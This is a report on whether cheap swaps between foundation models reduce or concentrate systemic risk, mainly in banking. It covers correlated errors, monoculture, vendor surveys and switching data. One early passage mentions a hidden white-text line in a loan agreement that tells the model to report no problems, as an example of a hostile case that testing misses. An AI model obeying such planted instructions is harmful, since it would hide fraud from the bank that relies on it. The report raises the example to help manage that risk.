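# Do interchangeable foundation models reduce or concentrate systemic AI risk?

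## What interchangeable models are and what makes AI risk systemic

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that other firms adapt to many tasks, from writing code to reading contracts. Most users rent the model from its developer, the vendor, and access it over the internet. Several vendors sell models of roughly similar ability, so a firm can often replace one vendor's model with another's in a working system. Models are interchangeable to the extent that this replacement, called a model swap, costs little. Cheap swaps clearly help the firm that makes them, but their effect on systemic risk, roughly the risk of many organisations failing at the same time, is much less clear.

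Imagine a bank that uses AI to review commercial loan agreements. Its software sends the model the text of an agreement, a page of written instructions and some passages from the bank's lending policy. The model lists the borrower's promises and marks any clause that departs from policy. It can also call tools to look up the borrower's record and to open a query with the legal team. A filter then strips out personal data and rejects answers in the wrong format, and a lawyer reads the marked clauses. The bank has contracts with three vendors, and the system can run on a model from any of them.

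To make the swap, an engineer changes the address, access key and model name in a few lines of configuration. The bank keeps the same instructions, policy passages, tools, filter, file of test agreements and lawyers. But changing the model also changes many behaviors that nobody at the bank wrote down, such as how the system interprets an ambiguous instruction, how readily it calls a tool, when it declines to answer, and how it treats a sentence in a contract that looks like a command. The vendor's own filters, terms of service and update schedule change too.

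Even the parts that stay may work less well with the new model. The bank's staff worded the instructions by trial and error against the old model and built the filter around its mistakes. The lawyers learned which clauses it tended to misread. This is one reason to consider the risk of the whole system, not just the model. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum of firms and experts co-chaired by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), took that view in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June. They wanted firms to test the complete system as well as each element, since a model can change while the rest of the system stays the same. The minutes record members' opinions, not the policy of either regulator. The same meeting also covered a limit to swapping: a firm that uses a model through finished online software, rather than hosting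 it, may find it harder to replace.

### Three senses of "interchangeable"

Suppose a bank replaces the model it uses to review loan agreements. People who call the old and new models interchangeable may mean only that the new one accepts the bank's requests and returns answers the bank's software can process, which an engineer can confirm in an afternoon. They may mean that the new model does about as well as the old one on the ordinary loan agreements in the bank's test file. Or they may mean that the two models behave the same way even in rare and hostile cases, such as when two schedules of a contract contradict each other, or when a borrower has hidden a line of white text telling the model to report no problems.

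A working connection settles nothing about the hidden line of text, and good task performance is not much better evidence. Suppose the test file holds 500 agreements and each model handles 475 of them correctly. Their scores are the same whether they failed on the same 25 agreements or on two entirely different sets of 25.

The problem is worse when faults are rare. If the new model has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 agreements, a random test of 500 has about a 95% chance (0.9999 to the power of 500) of missing it. When a test of 500 agreements finds no faults, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of agreements, which is fewer than about 12 a day for a bank that reviews 2,000 a day.

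The arithmetic does not apply to hostile cases, because the attacker chooses the input. The hidden line may be absent from all past agreements, and so from the test file, yet appear in every agreement that a fraudulent borrower submits next month. A bank can learn something about such cases by writing its own attacks and trying them on the new model, but it cannot learn this from an average score on ordinary work.

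Monitoring after the swap could catch some of what testing misses, but many firms do little of it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey of AI in finance with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. A firm without ongoing monitoring would probably learn of a change in behaviour through a customer or a loss.

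The more alike models behave, the less having several vendors protects the system as a whole. An individual bank would like a replacement model to behave exactly as the old one did, because that avoids legal surprises. But if every vendor's model behaved identically, every bank would make the same mistakes whichever vendor it chose. This would be a monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model or models that behave alike.

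### What makes a risk systemic

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee says a stable financial system can supply vital services to households and businesses and "absorbs rather than amplifies" shocks. It adds that firms' collective behaviour can cause trouble even when each firm manages its own risks well. Applied beyond finance, this means systemic risk is the risk of failures that hit many organisations at once and disrupt services that others depend on.

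A failure must meet both halves of that definition to be systemic. If one bank's system misreads a type of loan clause, the bank loses money and perhaps some customers, but other lenders carry on. If a spelling checker stops working in ten thousand offices on the same morning, many organisations are affected together, but they can still pay wages. In the committee's own example, which meets both conditions, many lenders rely on widely used models, or on the same open-source components, that share an unnoticed error. The lenders misjudge the same risk and so misprice credit. When the losses arrive, several important lenders cut lending at once, and firms that had nothing to do with AI cannot borrow. The committee compares this with the collective mispricing of risk that helped to fuel the debt bubble before the 2008 financial crisis.

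AI failures can coincide because of concentration or error correlation, and swapping models affects the two very differently. Concentration means that many users depend on one vendor, supplier or piece of infrastructure. Error correlation is the degree to which two models fail on the same cases, beyond what chance would give. Consortium members made nearly the same distinction in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025). They listed dependence on a few critical vendors, which can create single points of failure, separately from the use of similar models "even across different vendors", which can produce correlated errors.

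The July 2024 IT outage is a case of concentration without error correlation. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a flawed software update that temporarily took down important banking and payment services. The outage was widespread because many organisations had installed CrowdStrike's product, not because different products had made the same error. Competitors' products did not contain the update.

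The loan agreement example can also show the reverse, if three banks of equal size each rent a model from a different vendor. The market then looks unconcentrated by any measure of market share. Then a law firm starts using new wording for a borrower's guarantee, and all three models interpret it as a stronger promise than it is. Every bank now holds loans that are riskier than its records show, and a bank that switches vendors gets the same wrong answer.

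These failures also differ in how people would notice them. According to the June minutes of the Bank of England's consortium, the effects of an outage at a provider could spread visibly within minutes. Correlated errors may build up gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms. No bank in the example could find the pattern in its own files, because it would see only a few bad loans there.

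Concentration and error correlation often occur together. When many banks rent the same model, an outage stops them all, and they all share the model's mistakes while it is running. A second vendor helps with outages, but how much it helps with shared mistakes depends on how different its model is.

### The dispute over switching

The case for easy switching can start from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which describes reliance on a few providers as a source of systemic risk, "especially" where firms cannot migrate rapidly to alternatives. In one of its scenarios, an outage of one or several key models leaves many firms unable to make time-critical payments. A firm that can migrate in minutes would largely avoid this problem, provided that the alternative stays up.

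Interchangeable models help with more than outages. Vendors change their models, often at short notice, and customers have limited control over the changes, as consortium members complained in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. A customer that can switch models can refuse a bad update or a steep price rise. If researchers find that one model leaks data, a firm with a tested substitute can switch that day instead of waiting for a repair. Staff can also use a second model to check the first, looking closely where the two disagree. Industry groups add an economic argument. techUK, a British technology trade association, published a paper in November on how competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud computing could support growth in financial services, as reported in Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

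Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that the system becomes safer, mainly because a swap replaces only one layer of the AI supply chain. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divide that chain into five layers: hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models and applications. A bank that changes its foundation model may well still use the same cloud, the same make of chip and a model trained on much the same public text. Problems in those layers can therefore still affect the bank after it changes vendor.

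Switching models also requires software, and many firms may use the same software. A common example is a gateway, which routes each request to a vendor's model. If thousands of firms install the same gateway to avoid depending on one vendor, they all depend on the gateway. Firms that can switch quickly can also all switch to the same model at the same time. In its latest assessment, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee leans toward this worry in general terms. It says that advances in frontier AI are deepening interconnections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers", but it does not single out model switching.

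The two camps largely have different failures in mind. The first is thinking of a vendor that stops operating, changes, or raises its prices, and the second of a mistake that several vendors share or the failure of a component they all depend on. Both could be right about their own cases. They disagree mostly on empirical questions: how closely the errors of separately built models coincide, how often the new shared components fail, and whether firms that can switch vendors end up spread across them.

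### How many organisations use several vendors

The best academic figures come from a survey published in April 2026 by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. Of the 342 financial firms that answered the question about foundation models, 76% used OpenAI's, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Only 5% used none. The published results do not include the number of firms that used more than one vendor, but at least 130 must have used both OpenAI and Google, because OpenAI's 261 users and Google's 194 add up to 455, and only 325 firms used any foundation model.

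| | Firms | Use OpenAI | Use Google | Use no foundation model | Must use both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All financial firms | 342 | 261 | 194 | 17 | at least 130 (38%) |
| Fintechs | 198 | 169 | 127 | 4 | at least 102 (52%) |
| Traditional institutions | 144 | 92 | 67 | 13 | at least 28 (19%) |

The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums ignore every other pair of vendors. The average user of foundation models named between two and three of the ten vendors charted for the industry. The gap between fintechs and traditional institutions matters because a large bank's failure would usually do more damage than a start-up's. But the 19% for traditional institutions is a loose minimum, and the true share using several vendors could be much higher.

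British regulators have better access to large firms, though the published figures from their 2026 survey measure something slightly different. DIGIT reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of them in full. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in use and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships with such providers. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers made up 73% of those that firms named, while the top three model providers made up only 44%. In 2024, then, British firms' use of model providers was less concentrated than their use of the underlying cloud providers. The regulators warn against close comparison between years because the respondents and the scope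 changed, and they present the results as evidence about participating firms only.

Commercial surveys give higher numbers, which deserve more caution. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, analyzed usage data from thousands of its customers and found that 69% ran three or more models, though all three could come from one vendor. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* cites a survey by a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, in which 81% of chief information officers used three or more model families, up from 68% a year earlier. That figure includes models they were only testing. For live use, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports 78% for OpenAI and 44% for Anthropic, which guarantees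 only that at least 22% used both.

None of these figures measures the ability to swap models. A bank may use OpenAI's model to write code, Google's to search its documents and Anthropic's to answer customers, yet be unable to move any of these jobs to another vendor. Each vendor is then a single point of failure for its job. *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors* reports the one survey here that asked about switching. IBM, which sells software for managing AI, questioned 1,000 senior executives, and 71% said their organisation would find it difficult to switch its main AI vendor. The question did not separate the connection from task performance or behaviour, so "difficult" could refer to a contract, a data-residency rule or months of retesting.

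In the same survey, 91% said they could not see well enough how they depended on vendors, models and infrastructure. This casts some doubt on every vendor count based on firms' own answers, since a company may not know whose model runs inside the software it buys. Regulators are unlikely to fill this gap soon. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only a fraction of financial regulators collect data on the outside AI suppliers used by the firms they oversee, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

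## How much protection a second model gives

A second model helps only when the first one fails and the second does not. How often this happens depends on each model's failure rate and on how correlated their errors are.

### The chance that both models fail

Suppose each model fails on a share p of cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on p × p, or p², of them. Correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how far the real share lies above that. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making AI systems reliable by running many agents in parallel, uses the standard definition:

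ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1−p))

The bottom of the fraction is the largest gap possible, which occurs when the two models always fail together. So ρ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same cases. Rearranging gives the chance that both fail:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1−p)

With a failure rate p of 5%, two independent models both fail on 0.25% of cases. If their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both fail on 0.25% plus half of 4.75%, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times as often. At ρ = 1, both fail on 5% of cases, and the second model adds no protection. Agents that run on the same model can come close to a correlation of 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports 0.92 for one such pair. At that correlation, two models that each fail on 5% of cases would fail together on 4.6%.

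Suppose the bank from the loan example has 10,000 clauses to review, and its main model misreads 500 of them. An independent second model would read 475 of those 500 correctly, while one with an error correlation of 0.5 would read only about 240 correctly. The correlated model is still useful because it would roughly halve the number of undetected errors. But a bank that assumed independence would expect both models to misread the same 25 clauses, when the actual number would be about 260.

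Improving both models reduces joint failures much less when their failures are correlated. Cutting each model's failure rate from 5% to 1% makes a joint failure 25 times less likely if the models fail independently, but only about five times less likely if ρ stays at 0.5. This is because the correlated part of the joint failure rate shrinks roughly in proportion to p, not p².

This makes very high reliability hard to reach by adding models. *The Six Sigma Agent* sets a target of 3.4 failures per million and states that 11 agents, each failing 5% of the time, could meet it with a correlation as high as 0.99. That figure looks like an algebra error, because the paper's formula for correlated failure includes the term ρp, the correlation multiplied by each agent's failure rate. At a correlation of 0.99, this term alone is 4.95%, or 49,500 failures per million. Meeting the target would require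 a correlation below about 0.00007.

### Adding more models

For more than two models, researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of independent models. The idea comes from the variance of an average. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N models that are right as p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)ρ). For independent models the last factor is 1. Correlation therefore has the same effect on the variance as cutting the number of models to

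N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent models. Ten count as about 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) applied the formula to daily stock calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their error correlation was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. This is an extreme case because when all three models made a call, it was nearly always "buy", so they were all correct if the stock rose and all wrong if it fell.

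Some studies calculate the effective number of models from the models' answers instead of their errors, which can be misleading. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) finds that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how similar their answers were. Five models that were always right would count as one by this method, because they would always agree.

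Even when the effective number is calculated from errors, it does not give the chance that all the models fail together. The failure rate p and correlation ρ determine that chance exactly for two models, but Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that they do not for three or more. Suppose three models each fail on 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If the third always fails when any two do, all three fail together on 2.6% of cases, and a majority vote is wrong equally often. The same failure rate and correlation are also possible if the models mostly fail in pairs. All three then fail together on only 0.25% of cases, but a majority vote is wrong on 7.4%, which is worse than using one model.

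Chen recommends measuring directly how often all the models are wrong on the same question, since no vote or router that picks among their answers can then be right. On a mathematics test, all 67 models in Chen's pool failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those failures could come from faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong.

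### Failover, cross-checking and variety across firms

Error correlation matters far more for some uses of a second model than for others. It matters least for failover, the automatic redirection of requests when the main model is unavailable. Outages are easy to detect because requests time out or return an error. A running backup keeps the service going even if it misreads the same loan clauses as the main model.

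The joint-failure formula also applies to failover, with p as the share of time a model is down and ρ as the correlation between outages. If each model is down 0.5% of the time, a firm with one model loses about 44 hours a year, while a firm with two models whose outages are independent loses about 13 minutes. An outage correlation of 0.1, perhaps from a shared cloud provider, raises the 13 minutes to over four and a half hours.

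Cross-checking is a defence against silent errors, which are wrong answers that look normal, but it catches fewer of them when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose the bank runs both models on all 10,000 clauses, asks each a yes-or-no question, and sends every disagreement to a lawyer. If the models are independent, the lawyer sees 950 clauses and 25 errors get through. At a correlation of 0.5, the lawyer sees 475 clauses and about 260 errors get through. Because the models agree more often in the second case, a manager who judged the system by its agreement rate would wrongly think it had improved.

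When Zhang's trading system lost its connection to Claude on 23 and 24 November 2026, the trading rules that combined the models' calls kept working without Claude. But the other models gave little protection against Claude's excessive optimism, because they were too optimistic as well.

A second model helps more on questions with many possible answers, since two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that when three agents assign codes and two of them each miss a different code, a vote can still recover both. The benefit depends on how often models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model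 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Apart from shared errors, voting can fall short because weak models outvote a strong one. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, and on the harder of two test sets, a majority vote scored on average ten percentage points below the trio's best member. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by only about 2.7 points. Adding models also doesn't protect against failures in the software that counts the votes.

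A second model can also protect the wider system if different firms use different models. This does little for any one firm, whose own model fails as often as before, but fewer firms fail at the same moment. When the failures are silent errors, correlation between the models' errors undermines this benefit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that firms judging whether they could substitute a model need to consider correlation across their whole sector.

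### A hundred firms and two models

Suppose there are 100 firms and two models, and each model fails 5% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one model is failing 9.5% of the time (2 × 5% × 95%), and both are failing 0.25% of the time. The effect on the firms depends on how they use the models.

| Arrangement | 50 firms fail | All 100 fail | Average number failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use the same model | never | 5% | 5 |
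| Half the firms use each model | 9.5% | 0.25% | 5 |
| Every firm splits its work between both and cannot survive losing half | never | 9.75% | 9.75 |
| Every firm splits its work between both and can survive losing half | never | 0.25% | 0.25 |

Dividing the firms between the models does not reduce the average number of failures, but it replaces most of the complete collapses with more frequent collapses of half the firms. This is better only if 100 simultaneous failures do more than twice the harm of 50.

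Splitting the work between two models inside each firm gives either the best result or the worst, depending on whether the firm can manage on one model. A firm that needs both models fails nearly twice as often as it would with one, and all the other firms fail with it. A firm that can manage on either model fails only when both do. If models are easy to swap, a firm that needs both halves of its work done can survive the loss of one model by moving everything to the other, provided that vendor has enough capacity. But the firm must first notice the failure. If one of a bank's two models misreads guarantees undetected, half the bank's new loans are affected before anyone thinks of switching, and the bank survives only if it can absorb the losses.

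Correlation between the two models' failures raises the risk in some arrangements and lowers it in others. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that all 100 firms fail rises from 0.25% to 2.6%, both when half the firms use each model and when every firm can run on either one. For firms that need both models, it falls from 9.75% to 7.4%, because the models now fail on the same day more often. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that, in general, failures that tend to coincide make a system more likely to fail if it fails only when all its parts do, and less likely if it fails when any part does.

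### Banks that diversify in the same way

Economists have studied this trade-off in banking. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a joint failure more likely.

*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives explicit formulas for the model, which has two banks and two assets. The assets' values are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than a threshold d. Suppose d is 5% of s. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 5% of the time and both fail 0.25% of the time, just as when half the firms use each foundation model.

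Now suppose the two banks swap half of their assets. The banks become identical, and both fail when the two assets together are worth less than 2d. The chance of this is 2d²/s², or 0.5%. Each bank's own risk has fallen tenfold, but the chance of a joint failure has doubled. The extra joint failures occur when one asset is worth slightly more than d, so the bank that held it would have survived without the swap, but the other asset is worth so little that both banks fail.

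Whether this is a bad trade depends on how costly a joint failure is. If it costs exactly twice as much as one bank's failure, the banks should diversify fully. If it costs ten times as much, the formulas imply that each bank should exchange only a quarter of its asset. Each would then fail 0.67% of the time, and both would fail together 0.33% of the time. The banks should exchange less as joint failure becomes more costly, which fits Wagner's conclusion that the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low.

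A joint failure can cut off lending to businesses and also increase the banks' own losses. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, points out that healthy banks can buy a failed bank's assets, but if many banks must sell at once, prices fall and all of them lose more. Similarly, if an AI failure stops one bank from processing loans, its customers can try another bank, unless all the banks have stopped.

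The case against diversification weakens or disappears under other assumptions. Cadenas and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability. They find that diversification generally lowers each bank's VaR, and that if both banks diversify equally, the chance of a loss on their combined holdings does not rise. But combining the holdings treats the banks as if they had merged, so that one bank's gains cover the other's losses. The combined result does not show whether one bank failed or both, which is what matters for systemic risk.

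*Securitization and the dark side of diversification* (van Oordt, 2014) describes a more useful exception. Banks can divide their loans into senior claims, which are paid first, and junior claims, which take the first losses, and then exchange only one kind. This can lower each bank's risk without making joint failure more likely. Failover has the same advantage in the 100-firm example, because each firm depends on its second model only when its first is down. If half the firms normally use each model and switch to the other during an outage, each firm's risk falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance that all 100 fail stays at 0.25%.

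With more than two models, it also matters which ones each firm combines. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied model banking systems in which the damage grows disproportionately as more banks fail together. They found that the banks' overall exposure to risk and the diversity among them largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures. They suggest that regulators could encourage "diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks in a different way from the others.

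Suppose there are four models that fail independently, each 5% of the time, and every firm has a main model and a working backup. If all 100 firms choose the same pair, they all fail together 0.25% of the time. If they spread evenly over the six possible pairs, each firm still fails 0.25% of the time, but all of them fail only when all four models do, which is one time in 160,000. But the chance that at least some firms fail rises from 0.25% to 1.4%. The average number of failures is the same in both arrangements, so a regulator would prefer the firms spread out only if it gave extra weight to large crises. The firms themselves have no reason to spread out unless they bear some of the extra harm from failing together.

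## How easy switching changes which models firms choose

Easy switching between models also affects which ones firms use in normal times. It weakens lock-in, a vendor's hold over customers who would find it hard to leave. New vendors can then win customers more easily, which could spread firms across more models. But easy switching also lets every firm move to whichever model currently ranks first.

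Lock-in unintentionally preserves some variety in the models firms use. Suppose 100 banks chose their models over three years, while three vendors took turns having the best one. If switching is expensive, the banks stay spread over three models, and most use one that is no longer the best. If switching is free, all 100 move to the current leader and move together again when the lead changes. Every bank then has the best model, but any error in it affects all of them.

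### Two firms and one shared ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it never breaks down and is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value that neither firm can see. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available.

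A small example, with simpler ranking errors than theirs, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose three applicants would be worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A recruiter produces the correct order half the time and a random order the rest of the time. The algorithm produces the correct order 53% of the time and a random order otherwise. Each firm can then expect the following value from its hire:

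| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | $127,100 | $126,200 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $129,500 | $126,500 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then expects $126,500, about $600 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. Sharing the algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from $150,000 to $153,000, but lowers that of the second from $104,200 to $100,000. The second hire is worth less because the second firm gets the next name on the same list, whereas a second recruiter might have spotted a good applicant whom the first one missed.

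This happens only if the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, the algorithm's 53% falls within the required range of about 52.6% to 54.2%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its recruiter. Above it, the extra accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect, provided that two conditions hold:

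- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. This makes a fresh ranking valuable to the firm that hires second.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate rival more often leaves a good applicant behind.

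Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. They do not hold in every model. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one simulation with 15 applicants, the second firm did better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

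The losses in the paper's worked cases are mostly small. In one case with two firms and three applicants, the loss is about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551, where applicants are worth between 0 and 1. According to the paper, however, some choices of applicant values turn a positive total into a negative one.

The result applies to foundation models when their users compete for the same limited thing, such as job applicants, good borrowers or underpriced shares. It does not apply when a bank uses a model to read its own loan agreements, because that takes nothing away from another bank doing the same, although both banks still share the model's mistakes. Where the result does apply, easy switching does not get firms out of the trap, because no firm gains by being the only one to leave the shared model.

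### What applicants gain and lose

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) adds many firms and gives applicants their own preferences. Each firm has a fixed number of places, and there are more applicants than places. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The paper compares a market in which all firms share one estimate of each applicant with one in which every firm makes its own.

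The firms do worse with the shared estimate because it gives each applicant only one chance to be judged accurately. When the firms judge independently, a strong applicant needs only one of them to recognize their strength. With enough firms, nearly all the places go to the strongest applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough.

But applicants do better on average with the shared estimate. The same number find a place either way, because the number of places is fixed. An applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm now clears it at all of them, and so gets their first choice. With independent estimates, many applicants get offers only from firms they like less. The shared estimate also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications.

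The shared estimate mainly hurts strong applicants whom it undervalues, since they would almost certainly have been hired somewhere if firms had judged them independently. Peng and Garg note that their results do not address biases that a shared algorithm could spread.

Assuming a fixed number of places is reasonable for colleges, but less so for lending. If a shared model wrongly marks a group of sound businesses as risky, banks may lend less overall instead of lending that money to other businesses. Applying to another bank may not help much. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid all rejecting the same qualified person. They can if the errors come from random choices during training, because a model trained with new random choices may accept that person. If the data contain nobody like that person,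 only more data will reliably help.

Other papers question how much the firms lose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm is modest if firms choose rationally whether to share an algorithm, and that a shared algorithm that averages many independent estimates can match or beat separate ones. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of just following it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These results are about the average quality of decisions, and a small average loss does not rule out a rare failure that hits every firm at once.

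### How quickly buyers move, and where

The best data on actual switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from nearly every vendor and switch between them by changing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked its sales from February 2024 to October 2026. They looked at frontier versions, those in the top tenth for capability at release. After its first few weeks on sale, a typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival vendors took about four fifths of the lost share.

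Leadership among vendors on OpenRouter also changed quickly, which suggests that its buyers are not locked in. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's share of usage peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by mid-year, and xAI then took substantial share from both. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed that February. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), the five most popular models on OpenRouter all had open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and Anthropic had no model in the top ten.

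Firms cluster on a small number of models rather than a single one. In the median week, ten model versions earned 88% of the revenue that Zhang and colleagues tracked. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares. Dividing it by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of usage come from the same vendor. This chance was between 30% and 50% in programming, health and marketing, and nearly 80% in translation. It was lower for the marketplace as a whole because different vendors led in different uses. Figures for the whole market can therefore understate how many firms doing the same kind of work depend on the same vendor.

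Capability seems to drive these moves more than price. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, a lead of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about 15. With that lead, the better of two otherwise identical versions would get 94% of their combined usage. With a lead a tenth as large, it would get about 57%, so buyers do not all switch to a model that is only slightly better.

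They estimate a weaker response to price, with a version that costs 10% more getting about 7% less usage. They warn that the true response could be stronger, since expensive versions may have advantages that aren't recorded in the data. *State of AI* (2026) also finds a weak response to price, but the study was done with OpenRouter, which has a commercial interest in the market. Demirer and colleagues find a stronger response, about 11% less usage for a 10% higher price, when buyers choose between companies that host the same open model. This makes sense, because those buyers have little to compare except price and service.

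A firm can use several models and still rely mostly on one. Demirer and colleagues also examined Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to one model. Most of the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a firm that used several may have had only one vendor.

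Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual shift in usage happens within five and a half weeks of a change in the available models. But a new frontier version typically became one of an individual application's ten most used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. That leaves little time to test for rare faults, although some of the early use may be testing.

The speed of switching also depends on the task. In programming, a frontier version lost half its share of usage in nine weeks. The same drop took about seven months in role-play, and in translation the share did not fall during the first year.

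OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, and its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a model thoroughly within their own systems to switch more slowly, and most banks are probably in that group. The data are therefore better evidence of what firms would do if switching became easy than of what a typical bank does now.

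### Competition and vendors' spending on safety

If customers can easily leave after a data leak or a harmful answer, vendors have a reason to prevent one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this process. One vendor supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and both the firms and the vendor can pay for extra safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

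A vendor can charge higher fees for a safer model, but the firms that use it keep part of the benefit, so the vendor may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's economic model, a vendor with more bargaining power generally spends more on safety. This suggests that easy switching could reduce safety spending by weakening the vendor's bargaining power. But Tsoy's model has only one vendor, so it leaves out the opposite pressure to offer a safer product than a competitor's.

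In Tsoy's model, as firms' products become closer substitutes and competition increases, the amount a firm wants to spend on safety first falls and then rises, partly because competition reduces the profits that would pay for it. The model covers everyday accidents, such as toxic answers or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

The argument that competition lowers safety spending rests largely on the cost of delay and on who suffers the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a vendor may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. Using switching data and allowing for the growth of the largest vendors' revenue, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical frontier version's revenue falls by 67% to 78% in its first year. If it falls at a steady rate, holding a version back for four weeks costs roughly 8% to 11% of what it would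 have earned.

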